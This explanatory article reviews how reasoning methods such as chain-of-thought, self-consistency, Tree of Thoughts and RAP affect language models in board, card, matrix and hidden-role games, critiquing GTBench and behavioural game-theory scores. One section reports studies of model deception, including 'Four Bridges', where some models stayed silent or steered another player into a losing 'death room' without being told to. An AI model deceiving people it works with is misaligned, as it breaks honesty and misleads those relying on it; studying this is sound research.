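# How reasoning methods affect language models in strategy and deception games

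## The methods, the games and how play is scored

An evaluator testing how well a language model can plan against other players, bluff or deceive must first decide how to make the model reason. A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. When asked only for a move, the model can answer with a single word, but when asked for an analysis first, it writes a few paragraphs before the move and may well choose a different one.

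Since 2022, researchers have devised methods for eliciting reasoning from language models and tested them in games ranging from tic-tac-toe and tiny poker variants to Werewolf and Among Us. Games are useful for this because their rules are exact and the same situation can come up hundreds of times. The findings still conflict. A method that improves one model's play can worsen another's, and some methods change what a model chooses to do more than how well it plays. Some of these conflicts are real, while others arise because studies use the same word for different things or combine very different behaviours into a single number.

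### Ways of making a model reason

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The rules, the position and the legal moves | A move |
| Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting | The same, plus worked examples of reasoning or an instruction to think first | Written steps, then a move |
| Self-consistency | The CoT prompt, several times over | Several chains of steps, and the move that most of them end in |
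| Tree of Thoughts (ToT) | The position, with separate prompts for candidate thoughts and for ratings of them | A branching set of partial plans, and a move from the best-rated one |
| Reflection | An earlier decision, or the record of an earlier attempt with feedback | A new decision, or a written lesson for the next attempt |
| Scaffold | Whatever the surrounding code gathers: observations, stored memories, instructions | A move that the code passes on to the game |
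| Reasoning model | An ordinary prompt | Long reasoning, a habit from training, then a move |
| Thinking budget | A setting or instruction for the amount of reasoning | Shorter or longer reasoning before the move |

Direct prompting is the usual baseline, but it is less neutral than it sounds. In *GTBENCH*, a set of ten small games for testing models, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) end their direct prompt by demanding the answer "without explanation", which leaves the model no room to reason in writing.

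CoT prompting began with arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples before each question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when they showed the steps. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" also makes a model write out steps, without worked examples. GTBench's CoT prompt uses this kind of instruction.

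Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues help to explain the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it only extra computation. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as direct prompting, so the benefit seems to depend on writing out the steps in words before answering. Only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) improved, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than they did without them. These experiments tested 2022 models on school arithmetic, and neither finding necessarily carries over to games against an opponent.

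Self-consistency assumes that wrong chains of reasoning lead to many different answers while right ones agree. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question and took the majority answer, which raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, which in a game can be the list of legal moves. It also assumes that there is a single correct answer, but that assumption fails in poker, for reasons that take some game theory to explain.

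ToT breaks a problem into steps and searches over them. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. At each step GPT-4 proposed several next equations, rated each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and continued from the best five. With ToT it solved 74% of the puzzles, against 4% with CoT. Around 60% of the CoT attempts had already failed after the first equation, which a model writing from left to right cannot take back. ToT makes many more calls to the model, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such methods, notes that it uses a lot of computing power each time it runs.

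Game of 24 has no opponent, though. In the GTBench version of ToT, the model writes three candidate thoughts, votes on them, writes candidate moves and votes again. This procedure doesn't simulate the opponent's replies unless the model happens to include them in a thought. Reasoning via Planning (RAP) has the model predict the states its own steps would lead to. In a game, it would also have to predict the opponent's replies.

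"Reflection" has two meanings in this literature. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), it means learning across attempts. The model tries a task, receives a signal of success or failure, writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong, and reads its last few diagnoses before trying again. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. An agent using this loop finished 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-only simulated home. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), reflection means that the model makes a choice, reassesses it and chooses again within a single decision, without learning anything new about the outcome. Only the first kind of reflection lets an agent discover that a bluff failed.

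Reflexion is already a scaffold, since code around the model has to store the lessons and feed them back. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*, sort the parts of such systems into memory, reasoning, and an interface that turns game states into text and text into moves. These parts affect one another. Hu and colleagues report that in Pokémon battles, one agent facing a strong opponent kept swapping creatures when it should have attacked, and CoT made this worse. Copying the previous turn's reasoning into the next prompt made its play much more consistent. Someone who only compared CoT with direct prompting would have blamed the reasoning, though much of the failure came from missing memory.

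Reasoning models deliberate without being prompted to, because developers train them, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that lead to good results), to reason at length before they answer. Prompting such a model directly is therefore no longer a test without reasoning. Li and Shirado timed two OpenAI models on the same economic games: o1, a reasoning model, took 25.89 seconds on average and GPT-4o took 1.85. These models also differ in their training, so a cleaner test is to switch extended thinking on and off in a single model, as Li and Shirado also did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Varying the thinking budget in several steps is better still. Some scaffolds prompt for reasoning even in the direct condition, because they ask every model for a "private thoughts" entry alongside each move, which amounts to a short CoT prompt.

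### What the games demand

Researchers do not always classify games the same way. Duan and colleagues sort them by information, timing and chance, but label the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma "dynamic" in one place and "static" in another. Sorting games by what they require of the player is more useful for judging reasoning methods.

Complete-information board games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim require looking ahead. Both players see the whole position and luck plays no part, so in principle a computer can find the best move. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match loses. A player can work out who is winning with a short calculation on the pile sizes.

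In imperfect-information card games, players must act on guesses about hidden cards and manage what their own bets reveal. Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, is the smallest serious example. Liar's Dice makes similar demands, with dice instead of cards.

In a one-shot matrix game, two players each choose once, at the same time, and a table lists each player's payoff for every pair of choices. There are no positions to search, so playing well depends on predicting the other player's choice while that player makes the same kind of prediction.

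Social dilemmas set the individual's interest against the group's. In the public goods game that Li and Shirado use, four players each keep their money or put it in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. For each coin a player contributes, every player gets half a coin back, so the contributor loses half a coin while the group gains one. If everyone contributes, they all double their money, but each would earn more by keeping theirs while the others contribute. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure for two players, and its single-round version is also a matrix game.

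Hidden-role games require players to talk to each other. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tests agents in a three-dimensional version of Among Us and lists Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon among the other hidden-role games researchers have used. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the rules of Among Us. Most players are Crewmates with tasks to finish around a map, while a few secret Impostors try to eliminate them. Players alternate between acting privately and meeting to discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. An Impostor has to maintain a false story under questioning while the Crewmates try to find flaws in it.

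Duan and colleagues deliberately left such games out of their benchmark, arguing that fluent talk can help a player who reasons badly do well. That is a fair objection if the aim is to measure planning, but fluent talk is a large part of skill at deception, which board games do not measure.

### Equilibrium, mixed strategies and regret

A game is in equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A player can play an equilibrium strategy in Nim or tic-tac-toe by following a fixed plan, but a fixed plan loses in poker. Kuhn poker is small enough to show this by hand.

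The cards are King, Queen and Jack. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card, and may bet one more chip or pass. Suppose the first player holds the Queen and passes, and the second player bets. The second player surely bets with a King. If she never bets with a Jack, her bet shows that she has the King, and the first player folds every time. If she always bets with a Jack, the first player should always call. Let *b* be the share of Jacks on which she bets. The first player loses one chip by folding. By calling, he wins two chips against a Jack and loses two against a King, for an average of (2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*). Calling and folding are equally good when that average is −1, which gives *b* = 1/3. At this rate the first player gains nothing by calling more or less often.

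A plan like this, which picks among moves at random with set probabilities, is a mixed strategy. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains of thought, can distort those probabilities. Suppose a model's single chains bluff by betting the Jack one time in three, as they should. A majority vote over five chains, the number in GTBench, bets it only 21% of the time, and a vote over 40 chains about 1% of the time. Low temperature, the setting that makes a model's output less random, also makes bluffs rarer, and Duan and colleagues set it at 0.2 by default.

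Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best choice, given what the others did. A bidder who values an item at 10, bids 9 and beats a rival bid of 5 could have won with 6, so the regret is 3. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average play approaches equilibrium if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero over many rounds. Low regret against one predictable opponent is much weaker evidence that a player is close to equilibrium.

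Outside that setting regret can mislead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, testifying against the partner always has zero regret, whatever the partner does. A pair who both stay silent build up regret every round while ending up better off than a pair who both testify. Duan and colleagues found higher regret for GPT-4 than for the much weaker CodeLlama-34b in this game, and on inspection the reason was that GPT-4 stayed silent more often. (They also charge two points for mutual silence, although by the prison terms in their own prompt a switch to testifying saves one year.)

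### Win rates, NRA and ratings

A win rate is the share of matches won. It means little without knowing how strong the opponent was, how draws were counted and who moved first. In hidden-role games, it also depends heavily on which side the player is on, since the rules may favour Impostors or Crewmates regardless of who plays them.

GTBench is the source of the Normalized Relative Advantage (NRA), which compares two players' total scores over a series of matches:

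$$\text{NRA} = \frac{\text{A's total} - \text{B's total}}{\text{A's total} + \text{B's total}}$$

In win-or-lose games, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. NRA ranges from −1 to 1, and a player with 30 wins and 20 losses gets (30 − 20)/(30 + 20) = 0.2. For these games NRA is the win rate on a different scale, so 0.2 is equivalent to winning 60% of matches. NRA is 0 both when all 50 matches are drawn and when each player wins 25. GTBench plays 50 matches per pairing, which gives a result of 0.2 a 95% margin of roughly ±0.27, so the two players could be equally strong.

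In games with payoffs, such as auctions and the Prisoner's Dilemma, NRA compares the players' earnings. Its more serious omission here is that it ignores how much they earn together. Two players who cooperate and earn 100 each score 0, as do two who ruin each other and earn 1 each. A player who exploits a partner scores above 0 even if both would have earned more by cooperating, so NRA is the wrong measure for a social dilemma because it rewards being ahead.

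The GTBench scores also have a gap, because they count only matches in which every move was legal. In Breakthrough, a simplified chess-like race across a board, CodeLlama-34b completed 89% of its matches with direct prompting and 58% with CoT. At the lower rate, it takes about 86 attempts to collect 50 valid matches. Under a forfeit rule, a player who made an illegal move would have lost the match, but GTBench excludes such matches from the scores, and it excluded more of them when CodeLlama-34b used CoT.

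Elo ratings, which come from chess, combine results against many opponents. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. After each match, a player's rating changes by K times the actual result minus the expected one. Duan and colleagues start everyone at 1500 with K = 20, so the winner of a first match between newcomers rises to 1510. Because ratings change after every match, they depend on the order of play. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, avoids this by fitting all the results at once. It gives each player a strength *s*, sets A's chance of beating B at *s*<sub>A</sub>/(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>), and finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. When strengths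 are put on a logarithmic scale, the model has the same win-probability curve as Elo. A player who has won every match has no finite Bradley-Terry rating without a further assumption.

Both systems rank all players on a single scale, so they cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Averaging ratings over games hides further differences between players. In the GTBench ratings, GPT-4 is 183 points ahead of Llama-3-70b in tic-tac-toe and 146 points behind in Kuhn poker, but its average lead is 15 points, which looks like a tie.

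### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All of these scores assume that the player is trying to win. A model that loses money in a social dilemma may be unable to see the selfish move, or it may see the move and decline it. The first is a matter of capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and the second is a matter of propensity, which is what it tends to do without instructions either way. The distinction matters most for deception. A model playing the Impostor is told to deceive, so its results are evidence of its skill but weak evidence of whether it would deceive unasked.

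*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game to measure models' propensity to deceive. Four models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and in the fourth, the death room, a player loses a point. A player alone in a food room gets 2 points, two who share get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. One player knows which room is deadly and is not told what to do with that knowledge. That player can get the full 2 points honestly, by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where, or by keeping quiet. Across eight recent models, the share of runs that counted as deceptive ranged from 6% to 100%.

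Those figures depend on how deception is defined. Casey and colleagues use a broad definition that includes silence. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100%, but Grok mostly said nothing or went along with a plan that put another player in the death room, while Claude mostly proposed the death room to another player. Only one of the 392 baseline runs fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the speaker's own knowledge. Each run gets a single label, so some runs in which a model proposed the death room to another player may also contain false statements. A researcher who counted only explicit lies could still report a very different number from the same transcripts, so Casey and colleagues publish the categories separately.

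Deceiving and detecting deception are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. An Among Us testbed by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ranks models on each separately. A usable detection score has to count the truths a model doubts as well as the lies it catches, because distrust alone doesn't show that a model can detect lies. In Four Bridges, players who challenged a warning from the informed player walked into the death room twice as often as those who did not. Win rates in hidden-role games mix the two skills. An Impostor can win because it lies well or because the Crewmates are gullible, and when the same model plays both sides, a reasoning method that improves lying and detecting equally may leave the win rate unchanged.

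## Step-by-step prompting in card, board and matrix games

Wei and colleagues showed that prompting large models to write out their steps made them much better at school arithmetic. In small strategic games, the same kind of prompt has helped strong models little and has made several weaker ones worse. Much of the evidence on wins and losses comes from GTBench. A later study of matrix games examines what models choose rather than how often they win.

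### Ten games and four ways of prompting

Four of the ten games Duan and colleagues picked have no luck or hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough on a board three columns wide, and Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 matches. The other six are Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice with one die per player, a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation over peppers, strawberries and cherries, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Pig. In Pig, a player collects points by rolling a die as many times as they like, but rolling a 1 loses all the points from that turn.

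Each pairing played 50 matches of every game, and each side moved first in half of them. The models used direct prompting, CoT, self-consistency or ToT, and with every method they were told to beat their opponent. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, enough for a few paragraphs of reasoning.

The opponents ranged in strength from one that picked moves at random to one that used Monte Carlo tree search. This standard game-playing method simulates many continuations before each move (1,000 here), concentrating on the promising ones. In the four board games, every model scored −1 against tree search under every prompting method, which means it lost practically every match. This is a very poor result, because a player who plays tic-tac-toe well can always at least draw. In Nim with these four piles, the second player can always win, so a model that followed the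 known strategy would have won all 25 matches in which it moved second.

These scores are too low to show whether one prompt is worse than another. Scores against the random player are high enough to compare prompts, and there GPT-4 with CoT had the best score of all in the board games. Across all the games, however, CoT substantially improved only the small Mistral-7b-Orca, and the reasoning methods made the other models worse.

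Duan and colleagues also had models play each other. In the table below, the opponent always used direct prompting, and the scores are NRA averaged over the games.

| Model | Opponent | Direct prompting | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3-70b | GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-4 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
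| Llama-2-70b | GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that powerful models can make use of these methods, while ordinary models make more errors when they reason more. The drops in score support this better than the gains do. GPT-4, the strongest model, gained nothing, and the gains of 0.02 and 0.03 are tiny and may be due to chance. Other choices change the same average much more. Leaving Breakthrough out of the ten games raises CodeLlama's score with direct prompting by 0.09, which is more than CoT lowers it. Replacing Llama-2-70b with CodeLlama-34b, which is half the size but has extra training on computer code, raises the average against GPT-3.5 from −0.20 to −0.01.

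The table probably understates the harm to the weaker models, because GTBench discards matches with illegal moves. Llama-2-70b completed every match legally with direct prompting. With CoT, its completion rate fell to 90% on average and to 64% in Breakthrough, while GPT-3.5's rate stayed at 98% or above in every game.

GPT-3.5's small gain also depends on the prompt's wording. Duan and colleagues tried five other CoT instructions on the model, from "First, provide your thoughts" to a request to analyse the state and give a strategy for beating the opponent. All five did worse than direct prompting. One of them, "First, think about your current situation", is almost identical to the opening of the main CoT prompt, which produced the gain. If a change this small can turn a gain into a loss, the 0.02 gain is no evidence that CoT helps GPT-3.5 in these games.

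### Good plans and bad moves

To find out what goes wrong, Duan and colleagues read through 157 turns that GPT-4 played with CoT against tree search and other conventional opponents, and sorted the mistakes into five kinds:

| Kind of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Factual error: the plan is reasonable, but the move does not carry it out | 45.1% |
| Missed endgame: an immediate win or loss goes unnoticed | 33.3% |
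| Overconfidence: the model overlooks a risk | 15.7% |
| Misreading the position | 9.8% |
| Calculation error | 9.8% |

The shares add up to 114%, so some mistakes must fall under two headings. All five are whole multiples of 1/51, which suggests they are shares of 51 faulty turns, not of all 157. If so, GPT-4 went wrong in about a third of its turns, and in nearly half of those it had a sensible plan but then played something else.

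In a Breakthrough match under one of the alternative CoT wordings, GPT-3.5 gave a move that directly contradicted its reasoning. It wrote that its best option was to capture the black piece on c4 with the piece on b3, but then gave the move c3 to c4. This was illegal because it moved a different piece straight ahead, and Breakthrough pieces capture only diagonally.

In one Nim game, the reasoning itself was wrong. Three piles remained, with 3, 5 and 7 matches. The standard method splits each pile into powers of two (3 is 2 + 1, 5 is 4 + 1, and 7 is 4 + 2 + 1) and cancels equal powers in pairs. The fours and twos cancel, leaving a single 1. Removing one match from any pile makes everything cancel, and a player who leaves the opponent in that position can win. The model named the right method, an operation called XOR, but gave the result as 4 and wrote this in binary as 011, which is 3. It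 then took four matches from the pile of five, leaving piles of 3, 1 and 7. The opponent can win from there by taking five matches from the largest pile.

The missed endgames are simpler. In one tic-tac-toe match, the opponent had two marks in the middle column and the third square was empty. The model reasoned that it might later complete a line in the first column and played there, without considering the opponent's next move.

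These cases help explain why CoT works much less well in games than in arithmetic. The answer to a sum usually follows from the last line of working, but a move in a board game must be legal in the current position and still be good after the opponent replies. A CoT prompt doesn't make the model check either condition.

The overconfidence category is doubtful, however. Duan and colleagues illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma turn in which the model stays silent because both players were silent in the previous round. In the matches they coded, the model's conventional partner played tit-for-tat, which starts with silence and then copies the other player's last move. If the example comes from one of those matches, the model was right to expect silence, and testifying would have provoked retaliation.

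### Why voting spoils a bluff

Self-consistency has a separate problem in card games: a majority vote over five chains cuts a correct one-in-three bluff with the Jack in Kuhn poker to about 21%. The model bets only when at least three of the five chains end in a bet:

$$10\left(\tfrac13\right)^3\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 + 5\left(\tfrac13\right)^4\left(\tfrac23\right) + \left(\tfrac13\right)^5 = \frac{40 + 10 + 1}{243} = \frac{51}{243} \approx 21\%$$

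This arithmetic is not a result from GTBench, whose models may not bluff at the correct rate to begin with.

An opponent who holds the Queen can exploit the change. At 21%, a bet is more likely to mean a King, so calling loses 1.31 chips on average instead of one. Folding still loses one, so the opponent should always fold. The opponent's average loss over all the hands in which they hold the Queen and have passed drops from 0.33 chips to 0.21. The voting player gives up about an eighth of a chip on each such hand.

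The loss only appears against an opponent who adjusts, though. One who kept calling would lose 0.40 chips on average, more than against a correct bluffer, so a benchmark with such an opponent could make voting look like an improvement. In general, a majority vote pushes a probability towards zero or one, whichever is nearer. Using a single chain avoids this, as does asking the model for a probability and having code draw a random number.

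GTBench offers some evidence that the effect of randomness depends on the game, although it comes from direct prompting. Duan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 at its usual temperature of 0.2 play against copies of itself at higher temperatures, with 20 matches per experiment. At 0.8, the more random copy scored −0.34 in the deterministic games and 0.02 in the probabilistic ones. However, CodeLlama did worse at higher temperatures in both groups, so raising the temperature does not replace choosing moves with the right probabilities.

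GPT-4 outscored tree search at Kuhn poker. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was close to equilibrium, because ordinary tree search isn't guaranteed to find the right bluffing rates when cards are hidden.

### Estimating depth of reasoning from choices

Matrix games have no board to misread and almost no way to make an illegal move. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 13 such games, with 30 choices per model and game. Nine of the games are three versions each of a competitive game, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but a lone cooperator gets nothing. The remaining four are a sequential game, two Bayesian games in which the players do not know which of two payoff tables applies, and a signalling game.

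Jia and colleagues did not score how much the models earned. From the choices they estimated a number called τ (tau), which they interpret as the average depth of a model's reasoning about the other player. The estimate builds on level-k reasoning, in which a player responds to opponents who think fewer steps ahead, and it works like this:

1. Count how often the model chose each action.
2. Imagine a population of players who think to different depths. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players assume that everyone else is at level 0, level-2 players assume a mix of levels 0 and 1, and so on. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ.
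3. For each level, work out the expected payoff *U* of every action, given what players at that level believe about the others.
4. Turn payoffs into probabilities, so that a level-*k* player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(γ*kU*). The number γ (gamma) sets how reliably players choose the better option. At γ = 0 they all choose at random.
5. Average over the levels, and find the τ and γ that make the observed counts most likely.

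In symbols, the predicted share of action *a* is

$$p_a = \sum_{k} \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!} \cdot \frac{\exp(\gamma k U_a^{(k)})}{\sum_b \exp(\gamma k U_b^{(k)})}$$

In the baseline Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. Against a random partner, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. With γ = 1, a level-1 player therefore defects about 82% of the time, and higher levels defect more often. Over the whole population, the predicted defection rate is 74% at τ = 1 and 92% at τ = 3. With γ held at 1, the estimated τ would be about 1 for a model that defected in 22 of 30 trials and about 3 for one that defected in 28.

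A high τ in this game therefore rewards defection. Every player above level 0 finds defection more profitable, and the equations have no place for a player who sees this and cooperates anyway. For a model that cooperated in all 30 trials, the closest available description is random play. The highest τ in the baseline game, 3.895, went to Granite 3.1 MoE, a small IBM model with 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 3.352. It would be odd to conclude that Granite thinks more deeply about other players than o3-mini does, when it may simply defect more consistently. (The "high-punishment" version is not a true Prisoner's Dilemma as printed, since the row player gets −5 from mutual defection and 0 from cooperating alone.)

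The method also has trouble separating τ from γ because the game is the same for both players, so there is only one defection rate from which to estimate both parameters. For example, τ = 1 and γ = 1 give a 74% defection rate, but so does τ = 0.64 if players above level 0 never make mistakes.

In the Bayesian games, the word "depth" is misleading for a different reason. Each player has an option that gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does and whichever payoff table applies, so making the best choice requires no prediction. Some of the top scores also don't reflect good play. In one of these games, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus share the highest τ, 4.225, but Jia and colleagues also report γ = 0 for all three and a fit no better than chance. When γ is 0, players at every level choose at random, so any value of τ fits the data equally well.

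Another entry is hard to reconcile with the equations. OpenAI's o1 has a τ of 0.143 in the baseline Prisoner's Dilemma, which would put 87% of the population at level 0 and make o1's choices close to random. But the reported fit is nearly perfect, which is only possible if the choices were almost entirely predictable.

### The same matrix games with and without CoT

Jia and colleagues repeated the games with CoT prompts on 13 models. The direct prompt ended by telling the model not to include any thinking. The CoT prompt asked it to analyse the possible outcomes "based on maximizing your payoff" and to explain its reasoning step by step. Both prompts had already told the model to maximise its number, so the CoT prompt repeated that goal as well as giving the model room to reason. The repetition alone could raise defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

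Here are the estimates of τ for two of the models. An asterisk marks a direct-prompting estimate with γ = 0, where τ has no clear meaning.

| Game | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, baseline | 1.54 | 0.51 | 1.13* | 4.26 |
| Competitive, high stakes | 1.94 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 3.33 |
| Competitive, low stakes | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.04 | no stable estimate |
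| Stag Hunt, baseline | 0.60* | 0.87 | 3.39* | 0.27 |
| Stag Hunt, high payoff | 0.14* | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Stag Hunt, unequal payoff | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, baseline | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, high punishment | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, low punishment | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Sequential | 0.22* | 1.60 | 0.72* | 1.69 |
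| Bayesian, even odds | 1.97* | 4.23 | 2.01* | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, 90% odds | 1.95* | 3.07 | 4.23* | 0.56 |
| Signalling | 3.59 | 3.98 | 3.62 | 1.49 |

With CoT, GPT-4o's τ rises in nine games and falls in four, while Claude 3 Opus's rises in three and falls in nine. These estimates are too weak to show that CoT helps GPT-4o and hurts Claude. Five of GPT-4o's nine rises start from a value with γ = 0, and another is a change of only 0.01. All three of Claude's rises start from fits at chance level. Claude's falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma could mean that it reasoned less well or that it cooperated more often when it reasoned step by step, and τ does not distinguish between these explanations.

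Across 13 models and 13 games, τ rose in 81 cases and fell in 85, and three cases had no stable estimate. The near-even split is what one would expect if CoT had no consistent effect on τ.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning*, published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports estimates of τ that match those in an earlier preprint, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025). The preprint claimed that CoT helps models whose reasoning is weak and can distract stronger ones. The NeurIPS version omits this claim, and there is good reason to omit it, because noise alone would produce the pattern that seems to support it. Of the 65 estimates that were below 1 with the direct prompt, 49 rose with CoT, and of the 101 that were at 1 or above, 69 fell. But an estimate that is low by chance will tend to be higher the next time, and one that is high by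 chance will tend to be lower. Running the direct prompt twice would show how much of the pattern is noise.

To explain the mixed results, Jia and colleagues print two chains of thought from the baseline competitive game. One is from Claude 3 Opus, which had the largest rise in τ, and the other is from GPT-4o, which had the largest fall. In their account Claude started from a sound strategy and corrected a slip along the way, while GPT-4o started from the mistaken belief that its opponent would try to minimise its payoff. But Claude's chain contains the same belief. Both models listed the worst outcome of each option and found a tie. Claude broke the tie by looking at the best possible payoff, and GPT-4o by looking at the average. Both ended up with the option that pays best against a random opponent, which is the choice of a level-1 player. The two chains are therefore poor evidence for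 why one model's τ went up and the other's went down. (Claude's also ends with stray text from a chat window, so it may not come from the 30 scored trials.)

Jia and colleagues also had coders examine how three reasoning models justified their choices, without knowing which model had written each justification. OpenAI's o1 mostly compared worst cases, which suited the competitive games but made it too cautious in cooperative ones. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about what the other player would want, and o3-mini predicted the opponent's move but compared worst cases when the prediction was uncertain. These differences matter for CoT prompting because an instruction to think step by step doesn't specify what to consider, so a model that habitually looks for the worst case will do so at greater length.

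### How far the results apply to newer models

All the GTBench models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) gives one reason to be cautious about applying the old results to newer models. It reports that ordinary language models from before the first reasoning models lacked strategic reasoning of their own, while later ones are "not incapable" of it. Its tests include the 11–20 game, in which each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects a request of 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. A player's request therefore shows the number of reasoning steps far more directly than a choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where one step and five steps lead to the same choice.

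*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that studies of strategic behaviour have typically prompted models with a fixed script, without added reasoning or tools. It adds that recent work on frontier reasoning models complicates those earlier findings.

Jia and colleagues' CoT test includes two reasoning models, although they describe it as a test on models without built-in reasoning. With the CoT prompt, τ rose in nine games and fell in four for QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, it rose in four and fell in eight. Both models reason even when prompted directly, so the test doesn't measure what either would do without reasoning.

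## Search and planning added to the model

In GTBench, GPT-4 often played a move that did not match its own plan, or overlooked an immediate win or loss. A chess program avoids such mistakes by search, which means it tries moves and replies on an internal copy of the game and picks the move that leads to the best outcomes. Researchers have used language models inside the same procedure, and how well this works depends largely on what provides the internal copy of the game. In RAP, the language model provides it by predicting what each move would lead to. Later systems use a network trained on game data, a program that encodes the rules, or a poker solver.

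### RAP step by step

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced RAP for puzzles without an opponent. One language model serves as both the agent, which proposes actions, and the "world model", which predicts the state each action produces. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a state describes in writing which block sits on which, and an action might be picking up the orange block. A CoT answer to such a puzzle lists only the actions, while RAP also writes out the state after each one.

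The predicted states form a tree with the current state at its root. RAP grows the tree by Monte Carlo tree search, repeating four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down, at each state *s* taking the action *a* with the highest value of the formula below, until reaching a state with nothing beneath it.
2. **Expansion.** Have the model propose several actions from that state and predict the state each one leads to.
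3. **Simulation.** Continue from one of the new states to the end of the problem. At every step the model proposes several actions, RAP takes the one with the highest immediate score, and the model predicts the next state.
4. **Back-propagation.** Pass the scores back up the path and update the estimated value of every action on it.

The selection formula is

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c)}}$$

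Here *Q* is the estimated future reward of the action, *N*(*s*) counts the visits to the current state, *N*(*c*) counts the visits to the state the action leads to, and *w* sets how strongly the search favours less-explored actions. Suppose *w* is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times, trying action A eight times (*Q* = 0.6) and action B twice (*Q* = 0.4). A scores 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and B scores 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher estimated reward.

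The scores also come mostly from the language model. One is the probability it gives to the action, which Hao and colleagues compare to instinct. Another is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. For Blocksworld, they added a score for how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) writes the combined reward as *r*<sub>1</sub><sup>α</sup> · *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>1−α</sup>, where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the likelihood of the action, *r*<sub>2</sub> is progress on the task, and α sets the balance. Because the two are multiplied, an action with a very low likelihood scores badly even if it makes a lot of progress.

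With RAP, LLaMA-33B solved 64% of Blocksworld problems that took two, four or six steps, while CoT failed almost completely. But Blocksworld made the search much easier because the set-up allowed only valid actions, the goal provided a reliable measure of progress, and no opponent interfered.

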